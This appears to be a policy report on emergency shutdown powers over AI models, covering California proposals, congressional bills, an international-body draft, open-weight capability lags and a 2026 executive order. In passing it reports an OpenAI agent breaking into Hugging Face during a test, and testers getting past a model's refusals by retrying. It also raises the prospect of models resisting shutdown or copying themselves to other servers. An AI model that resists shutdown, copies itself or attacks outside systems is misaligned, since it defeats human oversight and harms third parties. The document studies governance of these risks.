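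Under the California plan described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would have to act first, and the state would step in only if a company failed or refused to contain the danger. Companies would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, and independent testers would check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers. This arrangement relies on the people who know the system best. But if officials must first establish that a company has failed, the company can delay them by claiming it is still working on the problem.

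Reporting deadlines matter as much as the power to impose a restriction, because an official who can act within an hour can do little about a danger nobody has reported yet. California law now gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The proposal would cut that to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent.

California's trigger is much narrower than MIRI's, and the state already has a scale for judging it. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The weak point is that an order would end when the danger passed, not on a fixed date, so the state could prolong a restriction by not declaring the danger over. The company would then have to persuade a judge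 to end it.

The panel behind the report also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists this as a separate power. Such a cap would be closer to a class-wide order, because it would restrict a way of developing AI rather than a particular model.

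None of this is law, and as of November California had no shutdown power of any kind. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on "real shutdown authority". A proposed ballot initiative would have given emergency powers to a new commission instead. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary from February, describes seven appointed members with specified expertise. California's Legislative Analyst's Office notes that the commission could also have delayed some increases in a system's capabilities. An appointed commission would be further from the governor's control.

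Some critics think no U.S. state should be able to trigger a provisional restriction on AI. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. California has practical leverage because many of the largest companies are based there, but its officials do not answer to users in Texas or Japan, and they may know little about what foreign intelligence services are doing with a model.

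### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to be able to stop their systems and report incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

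The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this revenue test would exclude a newly released model, however dangerous, because it would have no earnings from the year before. For example, the bill would not have covered Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

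The bill might also not have covered an incident disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. OpenAI had reported that an agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The department could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agent reached outside computers, but the bill might still not cover an unreleased model.

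On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline for changing the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which she had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. Trahan's outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but she had not published bill text by 26 November. The change could decide whether California's faster reporting survives. Neither version, as Broadband Breakfast describes them, creates a federal shutdown power.

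Yassamin Ansari, another Democrat, called after the midterm elections for a pause in advanced AI development, a new federal department and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* connects her demands to two companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, both in committee. They would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Congress would impose the restriction itself, in advance, without anyone having to find that a particular model was dangerous. That removes the risk of an official singling out one company, but it restricts harmless systems above the threshold and misses dangerous ones below it.

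The president would probably veto all of these bills. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, sees signs that kill switches might attract that much support, but is less certain of this than of support for export controls.

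### Comparing the candidates

Courts and developers could also hold the power. The table rates all the candidates on five tests. Most entries are judgements based on the texts of the proposals, because experience with AI so far comes mainly from developers and the American government.

| Who decides | Speed | Access to evidence | Independence | Legitimacy | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
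| Head of an international body | Hours | Good for declared training runs | Fair, but the council controls reappointment | Member states agreed to the power | Repeating short orders to avoid a vote |
| Council of states | A day or more | Second-hand | Low, since the members are governments | High if many states belong | Targeting a rival's companies |
| National safety institutes | Days to months | Very good for models at home | Fair, but governments employ them | Moderate | Leniency towards companies at home |
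| European Commission | Probably weeks | Good once the company answers | Fair | High within the EU | Restrictions with no end date |
| One government's executive | Hours | Varies | Low | Elected, but only at home | Retaliation or favouritism |
| Court | Hours to weeks | What the parties present | High | High at home | Limited |
| Developer | Minutes to hours | The best | None | None | Hiding a danger to protect sales |

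The developer is best placed to act quickly. Anthropic disabled its two models on the evening it received the June letter, and no authority could have done so without its help. A company can also recognise a problem before outsiders do. But it loses money by stopping, and it may lose customers to a competitor that carries on. Alaga and Schuett have proposed that developers coordinate their pauses based on evaluations, which would reduce the risk of losing customers to competitors. But a company that doubts its own test results would still be deciding whether to halt its own product.

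A judge has no stake in the AI market and can move quickly when necessary. American federal judges can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days at first, which already resembles a short emergency listing. But a judge has to wait for someone to bring a case and depends on that party's experts. The libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. California's version would hold that hearing after the order takes effect, which suits a fast-moving threat better, as long as the hearing comes within days.

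Better evidence would help anyone who might be given the power to trigger a restriction, except perhaps the developer. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. With regular audits, an official would already have a record of the model when an emergency began, and could rely less on the company's account when deciding quickly. Audits would not settle who should give the order.

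On these tests, an official at a technical body is the best choice for the first few days, when speed and expertise matter most. That official is a poor choice to decide whether the restriction should continue, because by then there is time for a hearing and the harm to the company and its users is growing. Both MIRI drafts divide the decisions this way, though they leave out the court. Until an international body exists, only national governments, the EU and possibly states such as California can compel a company to stop. Their power would be safest with a fixed end date and a quick hearing.

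### Capture, false alarms and vetoes

One objection is that the companies would gain influence over whoever can trigger a restriction. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor who depends on a laboratory for access and future work has a reason to soften a finding. The Californian panel's answer is to license auditors and consider having the state assign them, so that companies no longer choose who tests them. This would help, though auditors could still hope for jobs at the companies later.

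Governments can also misuse the power for political ends. The Cato Institute warns that a president could shut down a model because its answers were politically unwelcome, and critics suspected that the June order was retaliation. Cato wants a threshold for catastrophic harm that leaves little to interpretation. It points to a draft law from Anthropic that uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and counts people seriously injured as well as those killed. A numerical threshold limits what an official can claim, but someone still has to predict whether a model will cause that much harm. The threshold makes that prediction easier to challenge but not much more accurate.

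In the MIRI drafts, the pressure would fall on the director-general, who serves a four-year term and can serve one more. Under the US–China draft, either government can block the second term, so a director-general who wants to stay has reason to avoid offending either of them. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

False alarms are a harder problem because dangerous models should be rare. Suppose an agency monitors 200 training runs a year and two of them are dangerous. If its test flags 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of harmless ones, it would flag on average 1.8 dangerous runs and 9.9 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be right.

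A short restriction makes this error rate easier to accept. The agency could pause every flagged run for thirty days and use the time for a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, 1.6 dangerous runs and 0.5 harmless ones would stay paused, and about 77 per cent of the continuing restrictions would be right. The agency would also delay about nine harmless runs by a month each year, and release one in ten of the dangerous runs that the first test had caught. Real tests often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Even so, the example supports a low standard of evidence for the first thirty days and a higher one for continuing the restriction.

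The last objection is that a great power would veto any restriction on its own companies. The US–China draft would let it do so, at the latest on day 31. Scher and colleagues accept this because the agreement cannot work without both countries, and because a council with fewer members can change the rules faster. They also expect other powerful states to join only if it suits their interests.

The fifteen-state draft avoids the formal veto, but that may not change much in practice. A majority could vote to keep a restriction that the United States opposed, and the United States could then ignore it or leave the treaty with twelve months' notice. Other members could respond with sanctions, but that would start a large dispute over a single training limit. A thirty-day restriction that great powers will obey may therefore restrain them more than a longer one that they have formally accepted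 but might ignore.

If some veto is unavoidable, the treaty should at least specify when it can first be used. Allowing vetoes only from day 31 would give inspectors a month to gather evidence, and a government that wanted to lift the restriction could do so only once the other members had that evidence. If vetoes were allowed from day 1, a government could end the restriction before inspectors had examined anything.

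## Whether provisional restriction works for AI capabilities that spread on release

An emergency order can stop people from using an AI model only while someone still controls access to it. The June 2026 order worked within hours because both Claude models were hosted. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 three days earlier, people could have kept running their own copies despite the order.

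A restriction also loses value as other developers catch up. The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay private, according to recent measurements. A long restriction on one hosted model could therefore outlast most of its benefit. Restricting a model before release avoids having to recall it, but the American scheme for pre-release restriction is voluntary, its rules are secret, and it reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

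### Four ways a capability spreads

A capability can reach new users through a hosted model, through published weights, through copying a model's answers, or because another developer builds something similar independently.

| Route | What an order can still stop | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | All further use | After users have carried out an attack or saved harmful code |
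| Published weights | Downloads from large sites and use through commercial hosts | Once people beyond the authority's reach hold copies |
| Copying through outputs | Further collection of answers | Once the copier has saved enough answers to train a model |
| Independent rediscovery | Work by developers under the authority's jurisdiction | Once a developer elsewhere has trained a comparable model |

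*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, explains why publishing a model's weights is so hard to reverse. A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused the institute's tasks, but testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

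An early order can interrupt distillation, in which a copier trains a new model on an existing model's answers, but it cannot recover answers the copier has already saved. If the copier then publishes the new model's weights, the capability spreads that way too.

Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to block, because the second developer may learn nothing from the first except that the capability is possible. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in the British institute's cyber tests. The institute thought GPT-5.5's results suggested that such gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The models appeared so close together that OpenAI had probably begun its work before it knew of Anthropic's result, so they are better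 evidence of parallel development than of imitation.

Drugs spread differently from AI models because people use them up. Somebody has to make, ship and sell every new dose of a nitazene, so a ban that comes two years late can still block the next shipment. A model's weights remain after use, and one surviving copy can be duplicated any number of times at almost no cost. Running a model still takes computing power, which gives governments some leverage over large users.

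This difference affects how much evidence an authority needs. In the earlier example of a drug whose users double every three months, restricting first was worthwhile if harm was at least 8 per cent likely and the ban stopped all further spread. If an equally burdensome ban prevented only 1 per cent of new users, harm would have to be about 90 per cent likely. An order against model weights that thousands of people have already copied may be no more effective. Before publication, the balance favours restriction, because an authority can end a mistaken delay but cannot undo a mistaken decision to allow release.

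### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI measures general capability with an index combining scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

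The method favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if that model beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of simulated recalculations of the scores. When the researchers required the open model's actual score to be higher than the older leader's, the gap grew to six months.

AISI tested only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks and giving each model five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest were for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

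The institute also ran longer simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The institute treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

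Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, has a newer cyber figure. On 16 October 2026, it put GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
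| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI's own estimates of the gap fell between 2025 and 2026, but AISI does not claim to know whether open models will match the large gains closed models made in April.

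The general index may understate the gap between open and closed models because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed laboratories keep some of their best models unreleased. AISI, however, probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to tune its setup for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

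### Thirty days, twelve months and two years

If an order takes a closed model offline on the day of its release, and an open-weight model with the same dangerous capability appears four months later, the order keeps the capability scarce for at most four months. The last column shows the same calculation for a lag of seven months.

| Length of restriction | Time it keeps the capability scarce, with a four-month lag | Time left after an open equivalent appears | Share of the restriction that is useful | Share with a seven-month lag |
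|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | None | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months | 33% | 58% |
| 2 years | 4 months | 20 months | 17% | 29% |

A two-year order, the standard length of American temporary drug scheduling, would keep restricting one company's customers for twenty months after everyone else could download an equivalent. The June order ended after 18 days, well within even the shorter lag.

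Delay before the order also uses up the four-month lag. Britain restricted methoxetamine 31 days after the government asked for advice. The same delay for an AI model would leave about three months. The DEA's order on seven nitazenes came 111 days after public notice, a delay that would leave less than two weeks. If the delay is counted from the DEA's first letter to the health department, the order would have come two months after the lag had ended.

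The calculation assumes that the average lag applies to the particular capability that worries the authority. It also assumes that some open-weight developer chooses to publish, and that no other closed model already offers the same capability. Anthropic disputed the last assumption in June, arguing that other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

The least certain assumption is that the order does not change the lag. If open-weight developers catch up mainly by distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers, they cannot start until they have access, so withholding the model delays them too. If they make their own discoveries, they keep working during the restriction and the closed model loses part of its lead. The measured lag is consistent with either case, because it compares only release dates. Evaluating how much distillation contributes to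 open models would help an authority decide how long a restriction should last.

An order that names one model may also be out of date before it expires. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that rate, a laboratory would release about seven more models during a twelve-month restriction on the first. The authority would need a new order for each model, or a single order defined by a level of capability.

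### The June 2026 executive order

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the President had signed an order meant to let officials examine powerful models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design the following arrangement:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
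2. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the relevant section of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Unlike an emergency listing, the order gives an official who finds a serious danger on day 29 no new power to stop the release. The government could still use export controls, as it did with Fable 5.

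The 30 days also end earlier than many press reports suggested. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the period comes before release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no deadline for public access. The government and a developer could agree to limit a model to those partners indefinitely. R&D World reports that the period was shortened from 90 days. Even 30 days is a large part of a 49-day release cycle, although the review can run alongside other launch preparations.

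### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a delay before the framework was ready. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had planned an open launch that day but changed the plan at the government's request. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

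The government apparently went further than choosing a list of partners. Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to reporting quoted in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Thezvi doubted that officials clearly understood what that meant, since a model may reproduce one of Mythos's findings without matching all of its abilities.

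OpenAI had strong reasons to agree, because Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks when the limited release began. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the limited release, reached a similar conclusion. That seems a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI, though one case does not show that the government would punish every refusal.

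The episode showed that a staged release can be quick and does not require customers to give up a model they already depend on. But OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no end date for the limit, and the government published no finding that outsiders could check.

Such a delay also leaves the developer free to train and use the model internally. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted in the same blog post, expected this to widen the gap between public models and the laboratories' own. A limit on public release would not address dangers such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

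### A framework nobody can read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished in September.

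The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to institutes such as AISI, which test American models and could lose early access to them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do well or badly on them. But companies need to know whether a model is likely to be covered. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing a threshold of computing power or capability and keeping the detailed tests classified. Publishing the threshold would not reveal how to defeat the tests, and it would make it harder for officials to treat similar companies differently.

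There is little public evidence of how the framework has worked. Accounts up to late October do not report how many models officials have examined, whether any review led to a delay, or what the reviewers found. Law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes two newer measures from the autumn. In September, companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. A new federal task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI and is due to report around the beginning of February 2027, based on the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As the firms describe them, neither measure creates a power to hold back a model.

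### Is provisional restriction futile?

The argument that provisional restriction is futile rests on the measured lag before open models catch up. If an equivalent model will be freely available in four to seven months, an order can affect only who has the capability until then. Law-abiding customers lose access immediately, while an attacker can wait for an open model, whose use nobody can monitor. A ban may even push users to open models sooner, much as listing fentanyl variants may have helped push suppliers to other opioids.

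This argument is convincing against long restrictions on a single hosted model but weaker against short ones, because a few months can be useful if somebody uses them to prepare for what follows.

**Time for patching** is the best-supported benefit. Before June, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. R&D World reports that in the first month Mozilla used the model to help fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. An attacker who obtained a similar model later would have fewer of these flaws to find. Executive Order 14409 also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

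Defenders gain little from a patch until users install it. In tests reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model analyzed published security fixes to work out what they repaired. It took 31 minutes to first demonstrate an attack on the core of Windows, and at most 5.7 hours to produce a full exploit. Companies often take longer than that to install a patch, because they have to test it and may have to shut systems down. Anthropic found that its public models could also build such exploits, though fewer, when their safeguards were switched off.

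Open-weight models can now produce some working software attacks. According to Epoch AI's summary of a report of 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A restriction therefore gives defenders useful time only if companies can install the fixes before an open model catches up. It also helps mainly with software. There is no equivalent of a software patch for a biological weapon, and developing vaccines or other protections may take much longer than an open model takes to catch up.

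Governments can also limit the use of open models by controlling chips and hosting. A business that wants to serve millions of users needs a data centre, and a government can order commercial hosts in its territory to stop running a model. The blogger thezvi thinks the United States could stop most use of open models this way. An attacker needs far less computing power. At advertised prices, a full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Control over hosting can reduce how widely a model is used, but it does little against a small group that needs only one successful attack.

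A standstill before publication answers the futility argument more directly. If developers had to wait 30 days between finishing an open-weight model and publishing it, testers could examine the model while an order could still prevent any copies from circulating. The public would get the model a month later, and the authority could extend the delay if the tests found something serious. The rule would have to be binding, because a developer that ignored a voluntary request could publish the model in an afternoon, and the release could not be undone.

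### Costs to defenders and researchers

Restrictions keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during OpenAI's breach of the company, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a defence that stops one attack can then prevent millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Both points can be true, since an open model may help a capable security company and leave a hospital worse off.

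A staged release has a similar drawback, because the chosen partners get protection first. Fixes to shared products such as Firefox eventually help everyone who installs them, but a small foreign company cannot use the restricted model to search its own software for flaws. The June order calls on agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it makes no similar provision for defenders in other countries.

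Researchers also need model weights for some work. They can adapt an open model to a specialised task, run it without sending data to its developer, and rely on it not to change or disappear during a study. AISI's transparency team uses weights for part of its safety research. A 30-day standstill would hardly disrupt this work. An indefinite one could prevent outside researchers from studying the models that governments consider most dangerous, although controlled access at a secure laboratory would meet some of the need.

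### Developers outside the regime

American restrictions before release cover few of the models that determine the lag. According to The Next Web, the White House framework does not cover open-source models so far. Even if it did, Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek could publish without taking part. Some American agencies and states have blocked DeepSeek on official devices to protect government data, but those bans do not stop anyone else from downloading the weights.

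Delays imposed only on American companies would also narrow their lead. The commentators in thezvi's post put Chinese models about nine months behind in June, a longer lag than the measurements suggest. If each American release took two extra months and Chinese developers kept their current pace, a nine-month lead would shrink to seven. A four-month lead would shrink to two, and defenders outside the partner group would have much less time to use a new model before open equivalents appeared.

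Curran thought it unlikely but possible that China would agree to the same staggered schedule. China's developers would lose some speed, but its government would gain time to protect its networks from the same models. Without such an agreement, a binding American standstill on open weights would not have stopped the publication of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro.
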